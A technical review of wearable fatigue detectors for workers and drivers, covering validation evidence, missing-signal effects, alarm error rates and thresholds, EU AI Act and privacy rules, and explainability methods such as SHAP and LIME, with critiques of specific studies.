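An independent comparison of other trackers found larger errors. Zhai and colleagues tested their three devices on 28 patients in a sleep laboratory, and all three were poor at recognising deep sleep, so a forecast based on deep sleep would start from unreliable data. The headband did best, with a median F1 score of 0.62 averaged over the stages of sleep. This doesn't contradict the 93%, because telling sleep from waking is easier than telling the stages apart.

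The evidence for the alertness score itself is less direct. *The effects of different fatigue levels on brain–behavior relationships in driving* states that independent laboratory and workplace studies have validated SAFTE, but it cites work by Steven Hursh, who developed the model. Hursh is also an author of a field validation with flight attendants for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which Fatigue Science lists on its *Research & Validation* page. Employers should give more weight to tests by people with no stake in the model, though a developer's involvement doesn't make a result wrong.

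Researchers have also used the score without testing it. *Brain Network Changes in Fatigued Drivers* used it to sort 17 students into three levels of fatigue before looking for differences in their EEG. Medical Xpress' *Novel actigraphy device can provide objective assessment of sleep and fatigue risk* (2023) describes a study that plotted emergency physicians' scores against when their shifts started and concluded that the scores can indicate fatigue. But SAFTE calculates the score from sleep and time of day, so the score should vary with the shift schedule even if it is inaccurate. Comparing the scores with the physicians' reaction times or errors during those shifts would be a better test.

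Fatigue Science's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a web page that shows managers who is impaired now and who will become impaired later in the day. The current score and the forecast come from the same model of past sleep, so even the current score is a prediction rather than a measurement. A fair evaluation would compare each with the worker's performance at the time it refers to. *Dynamic models of occupational fatigue*, a 2026 review, found that validation is often incomplete across the field and that researchers compare too few models with workers' own ratings.

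### Lost signals

A detector also needs a usable signal, and wearables often lose contact or miss heartbeats. Styanidis, Lourenço and colleagues measured the effect of these gaps in *Impact of Missing Inter-Beat Intervals on Heart Rate Variability Features*. They used chest ECG recordings from 20 people who each drove a simulator twice by day and twice at night. They counted a two-minute window as drowsy if the driver's rating on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale was above 6. They deleted 15% or 30% of the intervals between beats from every window, either at random or in continuous blocks, as when a sensor loses contact for several seconds.

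The table shows the accuracy of three classifiers. The first three columns are for random splits, so the training data included the same drivers.

| Classifier | All intervals | 30% deleted at random | 30% deleted in blocks | New drivers, all intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 71.2% | 69.6% | 70.7% | 55.6% |
| Random forest | 78.8% | 74.3% | 75.9% | 56.3% |
| Gradient boosting (decision trees built in sequence) | 75.8% | 72.8% | 72.8% | 54.9% |

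Deleting nearly a third of the heartbeat intervals lowered performance by at most 4.5 percentage points, while testing on a new driver lowered it by 16 to 22 points. A developer with limited time would therefore gain more from reducing the effect of differences between people than from recovering every lost beat.

The experiment probably underestimates how much missing data harms detection in real use. The classifiers trained on windows with the same share of missing data as the test windows, so they could adapt to the gaps. Deleting intervals also left the remaining data accurate, whereas a loose sensor may record beats at the wrong time. The team used only simple features such as average heart rate and RMSSD, because gaps make frequency measures unreliable.

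Even a clean gap can change RMSSD, because RMSSD depends on the order of the beats. In the earlier example of four intervals (800, 820, 790 and 810 milliseconds), RMSSD was about 24 milliseconds. If the software deletes the second interval and treats the first and third as neighbours, the differences between neighbouring intervals are −10 and 20 milliseconds, and RMSSD falls to about 16. A longer window makes such errors smaller but doesn't always remove them.

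*Effects of Missing Data on Heart Rate Variability Measured From A Smartwatch* tested how missing beats affect different measures, using five-minute windows from 16 people in everyday life. When the wearers were at rest, the median beat interval did not change significantly even with 60% of the data missing. RMSSD and overall variability differed significantly once 35% was missing. The ratio of slow to fast fluctuations, which many driving studies use, changed with only 10% missing.

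Device makers have to decide how much missing data to accept. *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings* (2025) describes a Fitbit stress-detection algorithm that fills gaps in heart rate data with a straight line. For HRV, it discards a five-minute window if fewer than 20% of the beat intervals are valid or if any gap is longer than 10 seconds. A window could pass with more than half of its intervals missing, as long as the gaps were short. A fatigue detector that relied on RMSSD would probably need a stricter rule.

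But a stricter rule leaves more time without any output. Because movement spoils optical signals, a builder's watch would discard the most data during physical work. The remaining windows would come mainly from breaks, when an alarm is least useful. A field study that reports accuracy only on clean windows should therefore also report the share of working time those windows cover.

### Flat batteries and abandoned devices

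A detector can't track fatigue once its sensor stops recording. The suit that Keränen's team used can store about four hours of data, or half of an eight-hour shift. Mendes and colleagues list battery life, sensors that slip out of position and poor network connections at remote sites among the common problems.

Wearers make mistakes too. Wang's participants were young and healthy, and the study lasted only two weeks, but they still attached the device wrongly, forgot to switch it on, didn't replace the electrodes or didn't fill in the questionnaire. If all 12 people had completed every session, the study would have produced 10,080 windows, but the final dataset contained 2,640, or 26%.

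Comfort can matter more than signal quality. In Zhai's study, the headband matched the sleep laboratory's results most closely, but the median participant had valid headband data for only 53% of the expected nights. The figure was 69% for the ZKONE monitor, which had trouble with its Wi-Fi connection, and 79% for the sensor under the mattress, which people didn't have to wear. Among people with Parkinson's or Huntington's disease, headband coverage was 37%.

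Missing data limits how much fatigue a device can detect. If a headband detects 80% of the fatigued days it records, but records only 53% of days, it detects about 42% of all fatigued days (0.80 × 0.53). The real figure would be lower if people are more likely to leave the headband off when they are exhausted.

Wrist devices can collect nearly complete data under unusual conditions. In the simulated Mars mission, six crew members wore them for 520 days in a sealed facility as part of an experiment, and 98% of the data were valid. The researchers filled the gaps with each person's average for that time of day and that quarter of the mission. This is reasonable for studying long-term trends, but it would be risky in an alertness score. If a worker took off the band during a sleepless night, the software would fill in data from that worker's typical night.

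People may also have reasons not to wear a device. Mendes and colleagues report that workers worry about surveillance and misuse of their data, and that they accept wearables more readily when the purpose is clearly safety and not productivity. A driver who could lose a shift because of a low score has an incentive to leave the wristband at home or have someone better rested wear it.

### Do wearables reduce accidents?

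Mendes and colleagues found no consistent evidence that workplace wearables lead to a lasting reduction in accidents. Most of the studies they reviewed measured how well a device detects a risk, or how it affects posture, strain or behaviour over a short period. Because these studies didn't count accidents, they are weak evidence either way on whether the devices prevent them.

Accidents are also rare enough to make a convincing trial very large. Suppose 2% of workers are injured in a year. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate by the US National Safety Council that links 13% of workplace injuries to fatigue. If a device prevented half of those, the yearly injury rate would fall from 2% to 1.87%. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of workers needed in each group is approximately:

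n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.0187, n is about 176,000. A trial in a more dangerous job, or one where fatigue causes a larger share of accidents, could be much smaller. Long-distance trucking is a plausible choice, since Adão Martins and colleagues cite estimates that fatigue contributes to 20–50% of commercial vehicle accidents.

Researchers could also count events that are more common than crashes, such as lane departures, hard braking or near misses. A trial would then need far fewer drivers, but researchers would have to assume that preventing these events also prevents crashes.

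Comparing accident rates before and after a company buys the devices is not enough to show that they work, because the company may also change its rosters, train its managers or encourage people to report that they are tired, and any of these could reduce accidents. In a better trial, the company would make those changes for everyone and give all drivers the same wearable, but switch on the alarms for only a randomly chosen half.

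## Are the error rates acceptable where safety is at stake?

Whether a detector's errors are acceptable depends on how often people are fatigued, what they do when an alarm sounds and what can happen if the detector misses a case. When fatigue is rare, most of the alarms will be false, even if the detector has good recall and specificity. A stand-alone alarm would be hard to justify given the error rates researchers have measured when testing detectors on people whose data wasn't used to train them.

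### How many alarms are right?

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 periods of work, and the worker is fatigued in 20 of them (2%). With 80% recall, it detects 16 of those and misses 4. With 90% specificity, it also gives false alarms in 98 of the 980 periods when the worker isn't fatigued. Only 16 of its 114 alarms, or 14%, are correct.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds of fatigue after an alarm = odds before × recall / (1 − specificity)

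Suppose a detector catches 80% of fatigued periods and raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. If people are fatigued in 2% of periods, then in 1,000 periods it would raise 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so 14% of its alarms would be correct. On a night shift where people are fatigued in 20% of periods, 67% of its alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct when only 2% of periods are fatigued, it would need the same recall and a specificity of about 98.4%, instead of 90%.

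The length of each period determines how often false alarms interrupt the wearer. With one-minute periods, 98 false alarms in 1,000 periods is about one every 10 minutes. With five-minute periods, it is about one every 51 minutes.

Detectors have done worse than this example when tested on new people. Haryanti, Wibowo and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-driving fatigue screening from short-term heart rate variability with subject-independent validation*, used 30-second smartwatch ECGs from 99 people. They labelled the 33 people with a Karolinska sleepiness rating of 7 or more "non-fit" to drive. In a leave-one-subject-out test, their model flagged all 33, but also 60 of the other 66, a specificity of 9%.

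Song and colleagues do not report specificity for their test on new air traffic controllers, but it can be estimated from their accuracy and share of fatigued windows. The estimate is about 95% using the reported average recall of 23%, or about 73% using 67%, the average recall for controllers who had any fatigued windows.

The table applies these error rates to the same 1,000 periods. It also includes the sequence network by Kralikova and colleagues, as tested on new people in the DROZY data.

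| Detector | Recall | Specificity | Detected, of 20 fatigued periods | False alarms, of 980 alert periods | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Song and colleagues, lower recall | 23% | about 95% | 5 | 47 | 9% |
| Song and colleagues, higher recall | 67% | about 73% | 13 | 265 | 5% |
| Kralikova and colleagues, sequence network | 73% | 60% | 15 | 392 | 4% |
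| Haryanti and colleagues | 100% | 9% | 20 | 891 | 2% |

Random alarms would also be right 2% of the time. The real figures could be worse, because some of these studies left out people with mid-scale ratings, who are common at work.

### Choosing a threshold

A developer can reduce misses by lowering the score at which the alarm sounds, but this adds false alarms. How many it adds depends on the AUC, which in Song's study was 0.93 with shuffled windows and 0.60 on new people. If the scores of fatigued and alert periods follow bell curves of equal width, then:

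specificity = Φ(√2 Φ⁻¹(AUC) − Φ⁻¹(recall))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For the same 1,000 periods, this gives:

| Recall | Misses, of 20 | False alarms with an AUC of 0.93 | False alarms with an AUC of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 18 | 353 |
| 80% | 4 | 104 | 672 |
| 95% | 1 | 323 | 883 |

With the higher AUC, raising recall from 80% to 95% catches three more fatigued periods but adds about 220 false alarms. With the lower AUC, no threshold works well.

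The best threshold depends on the cost of each error. Let p be the probability that the person is fatigued, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of pM, and sounding the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. The alarm is the cheaper choice when:

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the alarm should sound whenever the probability of fatigue is above about 2%. Most misses do not end in a crash, so the average miss does far less harm than a crash. Haryanti's team set their threshold at 0.255, which would be right if a miss were about three times as harmful as a false alarm. That ratio seems low for someone about to drive.

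The team chose this threshold to avoid misses and reported the result on the same 99 people, so its perfect recall is a best case. Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, zero misses among 33 sleepy people would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 9%. The paper also reports a recall of 97% at the same threshold, and other figures in it match one miss. If so, the model cleared seven people, one of whom was sleepy, and flagging all 99 people without a model would have caught every sleepy person with only six more false alarms.

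### Do the probabilities match real frequencies?

Setting a threshold by weighing the consequences of missed fatigue and false alarms works only if the detector's probabilities match real frequencies. For example, the wearer should turn out to be fatigued in about 30% of the periods that the detector scores at 30%. Researchers call this probability calibration, which is different from calibrating a detector to a person. They often check it with a reliability diagram, which groups cases by predicted probability and plots how often fatigue actually occurred in each group.

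Haryanti and colleagues adjusted their model's scores with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to convert scores into probabilities. They then calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for non-fit and 0 for fit:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The model's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.200. Predicting the overall frequency of 33% for everyone would score 0.222, so the model did only about 10% better. The team describes the calibration as reasonable, with slight overconfidence at high probabilities. But their reliability diagram divides 99 people into ten groups of about ten, so one person can change a group's observed frequency by about 10 percentage points.

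Probabilities that are right in a study can also be wrong at work, where fatigue may be much rarer. In this sample, a third of people were non-fit. At a depot where 2% of drivers are, the odds from the model need multiplying by:

(0.02/0.98) / (0.333/0.667) ≈ 0.041

A displayed probability of 50% would then mean a true probability of about 4%. This correction assumes that sleepy people's signals look the same in both places, and that alert people's do too. It would not fix a model that misreads a new person's heartbeat.

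The heartbeat data may also be wrong. The middle half of the participants had heart rates between 110.3 and 111.1 beats per minute, a range of less than one beat. The spread in the large Fitbit study described earlier implies a range of about 10 beats. Haryanti's team reconstructed the ECG traces from PDF files, and an error at that step seems more likely than so many people having almost the same fast pulse. Their study is therefore weak evidence either way on how well heartbeats reveal sleepiness.

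### When the detector should give no answer

A detector should withhold its output when the signal is too poor to interpret. Haryanti's team kept a recording only if at least 75% of its beat intervals were between 300 and 2,000 milliseconds. The screen should also show "no reading" differently from "alert", or a wearer with a loose sensor may think the detector has found no fatigue.

A poor signal should not change the label. In an alternative labelling scheme, the team counted a Karolinska rating of 7 as non-fit only if the signal was also poor. A bad recording doesn't make a person sleepier, and a model trained on such labels could learn to detect poor recordings instead of sleepiness.

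The model's result may be uncertain even with a clean signal. The team therefore added a "review" result for people whose scores fall within about 0.003 of the threshold (roughly 0.252 to 0.258). Few people would fall in such a narrow band, so most of the 60 false alarms would remain. A wider band would be more useful but take more staff time.

During a review, staff would check the signal and ask the driver to confirm their Karolinska rating. But the model is meant to predict that rating, so a company could ask every driver for it at the start. The ECG would be more useful for drivers who misjudge or hide their sleepiness. Testing that would require a different label, such as reaction time, because the study treated each person's rating as the truth.

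### Early warnings and the worst-served users

A correct alarm can still come too late. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 140 metres in 5 seconds and more than 8 kilometres while a detector records a five-minute window of heartbeats. A check before departure leaves time to find another driver, but it can't detect sleepiness that develops two hours into the trip.

Accuracy per window does not show whether a warning comes in time. A better measure for a driver would be the share of lane departures or long lapses for which the alarm sounded at least, say, two minutes beforehand. Researchers would also have to report false alarms per hour, since a device that sounded constantly would score perfectly on early warning.

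A device can also perform well on average but fail for some people. One with an average recall of 80% could detect all fatigue in eight workers and none in two others. Recall in Song's test varied almost this widely between controllers. Developers should report recall and specificity for the worst-served tenth of users as well as the average. In a study of 34 people, that tenth is only three or four people, so a reliable figure needs a much larger sample.

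### How people respond to alarms and silence

A detector improves safety only if people respond well to it, and there is little direct evidence on whether they do. Song and colleagues leave response delay, the handling of false alarms and controllers' acceptance to future tests. Haryanti and colleagues suggest that quick follow-up checks could make false alarms manageable, but they analysed existing recordings and didn't test the checks with working drivers.

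Nordqvist (2026), in *Workplace wearables*, warns that devices become hard to use effectively if they keep interrupting work without a clear reason. This is plausible, because if only 14% of alarms are right, a driver who feels fine after most of them may start to ignore even the correct ones. Whoever receives an alarm also needs to know what to do, such as take a break or call for relief.

The absence of an alarm can also be risky if people take it as permission to continue. In the example, the detector gives no alarm in 886 periods, and the wearer is fatigued in 4 of them, so the absence of an alarm lowers the chance of fatigue from 2% to about 0.5%. With the lower recall from Song's study, the chance is still about 1.6%, which should not reassure a driver who feels tired.

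Suppose that, without a device, drivers notice their own fatigue and stop in 10 of the 20 fatigued periods. If they come to rely entirely on a detector with 80% recall, they will stop in 16. If its recall is 23%, they will stop in fewer than 5, and the device will make them less safe. If they keep watching for fatigue themselves and the detector catches 23% of the periods they miss, they will stop in about 12. The same device could help or harm, depending on whether drivers keep watching for fatigue themselves. A trial should record when drivers take breaks, including whether those who hear no alarm take fewer.

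### What evidence does each use need?

A stand-alone alarm needs the strongest evidence, because nobody checks the result before the wearer acts on it. The developer should fix the threshold in advance and test the device on new people over full shifts. The test should measure false alarms per hour, warning time, results for the users for whom the device works worst, and what people do after an alarm.

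A company could instead use a detector as one input to fatigue management, alongside rosters, sleep history and workers' own reports. More errors are tolerable here, provided someone looks at the other information before acting. The detector is useful in this role if it improves decisions that the company could already make without it. At a depot with 100 drivers, two of them sleepy, Haryanti's screening would flag about 91. If each follow-up took five minutes, staff would spend 7.6 hours checking the flagged drivers, compared with 8.3 hours for all 100.

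Researchers can use a less accurate detector to compare groups, since many individual errors average out in a large sample, but only if the errors are similar in each group. A detector that responds to time of day could make a night roster look more tiring than a day roster even if workers on both were equally fatigued. To check for this, researchers would need to compare the detector's output with fatigue ratings or reaction tests in both groups.

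### How European law treats fatigue detectors

The EU's AI Act bans most emotion recognition at work and treats the permitted uses as high-risk, which brings additional obligations. But as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains, the Act's introductory text classes fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion. It specifically excludes from emotion recognition any system that detects fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents.

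Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a car that uses cameras to detect drowsiness and can stop itself safely does not count as emotion recognition, but a smartwatch that infers moods, including boredom, from heart rate or voice does. A company that sells fatigue detectors for monotonous work should therefore be careful about adding a "boredom" score.

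Workplace monitoring can also make a fatigue detector high-risk. Under the Commission's draft, systems that measure fatigue, brain waves or heart rate may be high-risk if an employer uses them to monitor or evaluate performance. They are outside this category if the employer uses them purely for medical or safety reasons. A wristband used only to warn a crane operator of fatigue could therefore enter the category if a manager started using its scores in performance reviews.

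The draft counts pay, working time and rest periods as basic terms of employment, and it classes AI systems that make decisions affecting them as high-risk. Day-to-day changes, such as moving a break within a shift, are not covered. A detector that prompts an earlier break would probably fall outside this part of the rules, but one that repeatedly causes a driver to lose paid shifts might be covered. The law firm Faegre Drinker adds in *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026) that employers cannot use the Act's exemption for low-risk tasks if a system profiles people, for example by automatically evaluating their work performance.

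The draft is not binding. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), consultation on it ran until 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

**When the rules apply.** The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk rules on employment. Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed both in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

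A detector can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed this term to AI whose provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. The definition excludes AI intended only for convenience, user assistance or better performance. An alarm sold to prevent crashes seems to have a safety function, but whether it is high-risk also depends on other conditions in product law.

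For aviation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components. For machinery, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI, which could affect a robot that slows down when a worker's sensor indicates fatigue. The Act also has a high-risk category for road traffic, but the draft guidelines limit it to systems that directly protect critical infrastructure, so a bus driver's wristband would probably not qualify.

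Nordqvist cautions against assuming that a fitness watch can do the job of a validated safety device, and notes that a fatigue estimate is not automatically a medical diagnosis. But a claim to diagnose a condition such as sleep apnoea would fall under the rules for medical devices. An employer should therefore check whether the manufacturer tested a watch for the intended safety use, even if it measures heart rate well.

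### Privacy and discipline

Employers must comply with data protection law even when a system falls outside the high-risk category. Nordqvist summarises guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. Under this guidance, which was under review in October 2026, employers must show that health monitoring is necessary and proportionate. They also need a legal basis for using the data and must meet an additional condition for health information. A worker's consent is rarely enough, because workers depend on their employer for a job and may not feel free to refuse. Consent can be valid if the programme is truly optional and refusing has no adverse consequences.

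Workers have good reasons to object. Heart data can reveal illness or heavy drinking, and location records can show how long someone spends on breaks. Disciplining workers over alarms would also be unfair, given the error rates above. If only 14% of alarms are right, about six of every seven workers disciplined over a single alarm would have been alert at the time. The same workers might be wrongly accused repeatedly, because detectors perform much worse for some people than for others.

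Employers can argue that they are responsible for preventing accidents and can't relieve a worker they don't know is tired. The European Commission accepts that employers may have legitimate reasons to monitor staff, including workplace safety. A driver who hides their fatigue also endangers passengers and other road users, who have no say in the driver's privacy choices.

Sending alarms only to the worker would protect privacy, but a controller can't leave live traffic without a replacement. The device could instead send the supervisor a request for relief without the heart data or fatigue score. Nordqvist cites advice from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health to use the least intrusive means that achieves the purpose. Employers should also tell workers who receives the data, how long the company keeps it and whether anyone can use it for other purposes. Banning the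 use of the data for discipline or productivity comparisons would give workers less reason to take the device off when they are tired.

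## What do explanation methods reveal about a detector?

Explanation methods show which inputs a fatigue detector relies on, and they can expose mistakes in the data behind it. They have not yet identified a set of signals that reliably indicates fatigue, because the most influential features differ from study to study. Explanations also describe only how the model reached its output, so they can't confirm that the wearer is fatigued. If a model mistakes a fast pulse for fatigue, a correct explanation will attribute the resulting false alarm to heart rate.

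*On the Intersection of Explainable and Reliable AI for physical fatigue prediction* (Narteni, Orani and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two approaches. A developer can train a complex "black box" model, such as a neural network, and then apply a separate method to explain it. Or the developer can use a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation explains a single output, such as the detector's classification of the last five minutes as fatigued. A global explanation describes the detector's behaviour across a dataset. A driver who has just heard an alarm needs a local explanation, while a developer who suspects that the detector has learned to track elapsed time needs a global one.

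### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the input features and the winnings are the model's output. Let N be the set of all n features, and v(S) the output when the model knows only the features in group S. The credit for feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

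The second bracket is the change in the output when feature i joins group S. The first bracket is a weight equal to the chance that exactly the features in S come before i when features join one at a time in random order. The credit is therefore the average change that feature i makes over all possible orders.

Suppose a detector uses only heart rate and HRV:

| Features the model knows | Predicted fatigue risk |
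|---|---|
| None | 0.3 |
| Heart rate | 0.5 |
| HRV | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.8 |

Heart rate raises the risk by 0.2 (from 0.3 to 0.5) if it is added first and by 0.4 (from 0.4 to 0.8) if it is added second, so its credit is the average, 0.3. HRV raises the risk by 0.1 if it is added first and by 0.3 if it is added second, so its credit is 0.2. The credits add up to 0.5, the full rise from 0.3 to 0.8. Alone, heart rate would add only 0.2 and HRV only 0.1. The remaining 0.2 appears only when the model has both features, and SHAP splits it equally between them.

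Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other recordings and averages the results. This can create impossible cases, such as a heart rate of 60 beats per minute with an average beat interval of 600 milliseconds, which corresponds to 100 beats per minute. The number of feature groups also doubles with each added feature. The 27 heartbeat features that Duverger and colleagues calculated form about 134 million groups, so SHAP software uses shortcuts or samples the groups.

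For a global ranking, researchers usually average the absolute value of each feature's credit over many windows. If they kept the signs, a feature that adds 0.3 in half the windows and subtracts 0.3 in the other half would average zero, even though the model depends on it heavily. Because the ranking leaves out the signs, it doesn't show whether a high value of a feature points to fatigue or to alertness, so researchers plot the individual credits to find out.

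### LIME, gradients and attention

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains one output by fitting a simple model around it. It makes many slightly altered copies of the window, runs the detector on each and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. Narteni's team writes the choice of simple model g as:

minimise L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L measures how poorly g matches the detector f near the window x, πₓ defines "near", and Ω penalises complexity. For an ECG window, the result might be a short list such as "RMSSD below 25 ms: +0.12; heart rate above 80: −0.05". A related method, Anchors, produces an if-then rule. For similar cases that meet the rule's conditions, the detector almost always gives the same output. These rules tend to be narrow. In Narteni's data, the three broadest rules for fatigue each applied to only 11–13% of all cases. After the team loosened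 one rule's thresholds, that rule covered 43% of the fatigued cases and wrongly included 4% of the non-fatigued cases.

Gradient-based attribution suits neural networks that process the raw signal. It calculates how much the output would change if each point in the recording were slightly higher or lower. The resulting heat map over the ECG or EEG trace might highlight one heartbeat or a burst of slow brain waves. Plain gradients can miss an important feature when the score is already close to its maximum, because a small change in the signal then barely affects it. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a neutral signal to the real one. Another variant, Grad-CAM, uses a convolutional network's internal features and gives a coarser map.

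The choice of explanation method affects how well the explanation matches known brain rhythms. In *Towards Explainable Sleep Stage Classification using Single-Channel Electroencephalogram* (2026), integrated gradients matched the rhythms expected in each sleep stage best on average, and Grad-CAM matched them worst. SHAP came second, but its correlation with the expected rhythms was only 0.20–0.25 in deep sleep and below 0.07 in every other stage.

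Some neural networks contain attention layers, which multiply each feature or moment by a learned weight. For an EEG window, the weights might be largest for seconds 3 to 5 or for the electrodes at the back of the head, but they don't show whether the signal there raised or lowered the fatigue score. *Siam-ALS* (2026) notes that researchers have used attribution and attention to find the channels, frequency bands and moments that matter in tasks such as seizure detection.

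A heat map shows which part of a signal mattered to the network's output, but not what about that part mattered. If it highlights 20 seconds of a heart rate trace, the network may have responded to a high level, a rise or an unusually steady rhythm. *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-Based Health Monitoring* (Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues, 2026) splits the signal into parts that a specialist can name, such as the constant pull of gravity and the wearer's own movement in accelerometer data. The method gives each part a weight between 0 and 1, then lowers as many weights as it can without changing the network's output by more than a set limit. The parts that remain are the explanation.

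The parts add up to the original signal, so the trained network can process them without retraining and loses no accuracy. Kuschel's team applied the method to epileptic seizures and to recognising a wearer's state, but not to fatigue.

### Which features turn out to be decisive?

In the simulator study by Puspasari and colleagues, a model distinguished the first two half-hour drives from the last two with 77% accuracy on new drivers. SHAP ranked the average time between heartbeats as the model's most important input, followed by average heart rate and the power of slow heart rate fluctuations. This ranking shows what changed over two hours of driving, and fatigue may not be the only cause.

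The first two features also reveal a problem. Heart rate is 60,000 divided by the beat interval in milliseconds, so one should rise when the other falls. In the paper, both fall:

| Drive, after normal sleep | Average beat interval | Heart rate implied by the interval | Reported heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 781 ms | 77 | 90 |
| 2 | 729 ms | 82 | 84 |
| 3 | 711 ms | 84 | 82 |
| 4 | 661 ms | 91 | 76 |

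The reported heart rates match the implied ones to within about one beat per minute if they are read from bottom to top, so one of the two columns is probably in reverse order. The error seems to go beyond the printed table, because the paper's statistical comparisons also show both measures falling. If the model was trained on the same data, it could have recognised some first and last drives from the mismatch alone. The SHAP ranking doesn't prove this happened, but it shows that the model used the two suspect features most.

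The paper attributes the lower heart rate to reduced arousal from monotony, and the shorter intervals between beats to greater sympathetic activity. Either explanation would sound convincing alone, but the two findings contradict each other because shorter intervals mean a higher heart rate.

In *Exploring the Relationships Between Physiological Signals During Automated Fatigue Detection*, Kakhi, Khosravi and colleagues (2025) used correlations between pairs of signals, which measure how closely the two move together, as features. They calculated these from DROZY, the sleep-loss dataset with 14 participants. They say in their summary that the correlation between the ECG and horizontal eye movements was the most influential feature across models. But their most accurate model used only muscle signals and EEG, so it could not have used that feature. For this model, SHAP ranked correlations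 between EEG electrodes highest, such as the one between the left and right sides of the scalp.

That model reached 88.8% accuracy with three classes. The paper says in one place that the data were split randomly into training and test sets, and in others that they were split by participant. If the split was random, the correlations that most influenced the model's output might partly identify the person or recording session, because electrode placement also affects how similar two EEG channels look.

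The largest of these studies used wristbands in everyday life. *A Selective RAG-Enhanced Hybrid ML-LLM Framework for Efficient and Explainable Fatigue Prediction* (2026) describes data from 297 firefighters and police investigators who rated their tiredness each day from 0 to 100. The researchers trained three models to predict whether a rating was high or low, with the dividing line at 30, and tested them on 60 people left out of training. SHAP gave a different emphasis for each model:

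- **Logistic regression** relied most on the previous night's sleep, with longer sleep lowering the predicted fatigue.
- **XGBoost**, a set of decision trees built in sequence, relied most on age.
- **A recurrent neural network** relied mainly on recent sleep, the day of the week and whether the person was on shift.

The paper concludes that short-term sleep and heart rate variability are the most consistent predictors. This is plausible for sleep, but the models were weak, with AUCs of 0.59, 0.52 and 0.55, so the XGBoost ranking explains a model that barely did better than guessing. In that model, irregular waking times even lowered the predicted fatigue. Higher heart rate variability raised it, whereas in Puspasari's study lower variability went with fatigue. However, the wristband study measured changes in heart rate variability over half-hour periods, which activity also affects, while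 Puspasari's study used RMSSD, which compares successive beats.

Retraining a detector on different groups of features can show which ones help it. Duverger's team did this with a random forest that used heartbeat features, testing it on people left out of training. It was 90.3% accurate with features calculated directly from the beat intervals, such as RMSSD, 75.1% with frequency features, and 85.2% with all 27 features, so adding the other features to the first group lowered accuracy. The 90.3% may be too high, because the team preferred that group after seeing these results and scaled each person's data using recordings from both the rested and the tired drive.

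Across these studies, the "most important" feature depends on which data the researchers included. For example, sleep and heart rate can't appear in a model's ranking if it had no data on them. Recent sleep and the intervals between heartbeats are reasonable candidates when the data include them, but the evidence doesn't support a single list of important features for every detector.

### Rules for tired movement

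Narteni's team built readable models of physical fatigue from public data on 15 people who moved cartons weighing 10 to 26 kilograms for three hours. Participants gave a Borg rating every ten minutes, and a rating of 13 or more counted as fatigued. Sensors at the wrist, chest, hip and ankle recorded movement. The team left out heart rate to focus on these sensors.

The two readable models were a decision tree and a logic learning machine, which produces if-then rules that can overlap. One simple rule from the tree classifies a worker as fatigued if the variability of wrist jerk is more than 0.63 standard deviations above average. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so the rule responds to uneven hand movements. It covered 36% of the fatigued cases. The logic learning machine's rules covered more cases but were longer, and the broadest had seven conditions. A supervisor could read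 such a rule but might struggle to explain what it means in practice.

The team also explained an XGBoost model with LIME and compared the results. In all three approaches, the two highest-ranked features were how far the back rotates forwards or backwards and how much wrist jerk varies. This agreement suggests that the pattern is real in these data, but it is weaker evidence about other workers because all three models learned from the same 15 people.

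The researchers then searched for "non-fatigue regions", combinations of movement values with no fatigued cases. One region, with back rotation below 0.42 and wrist-jerk variability below −0.81 (both in standard deviations from the average), contained 20% of the non-fatigued cases. A second method found a region containing only 6% of them. Four rules combined covered 75% of the non-fatigued cases but also included 6% of the fatigued cases. When the team tightened the thresholds to exclude all fatigued cases, coverage fell to 42%.

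A device could use such a region to confirm that a worker is fresh, and raise an alarm when the worker's data fall outside it. But the region covers only 42% of non-fatigued cases, so the device would also raise an alarm for the other 58%. The absence of errors in the test doesn't guarantee that there will be none in future, because the team tuned the four rules on the test data in a way that ensured no errors remained there. Even with thresholds fixed in advance, a small test can't rule out a miss rate of several percent, as with Haryanti's screening of drivers.

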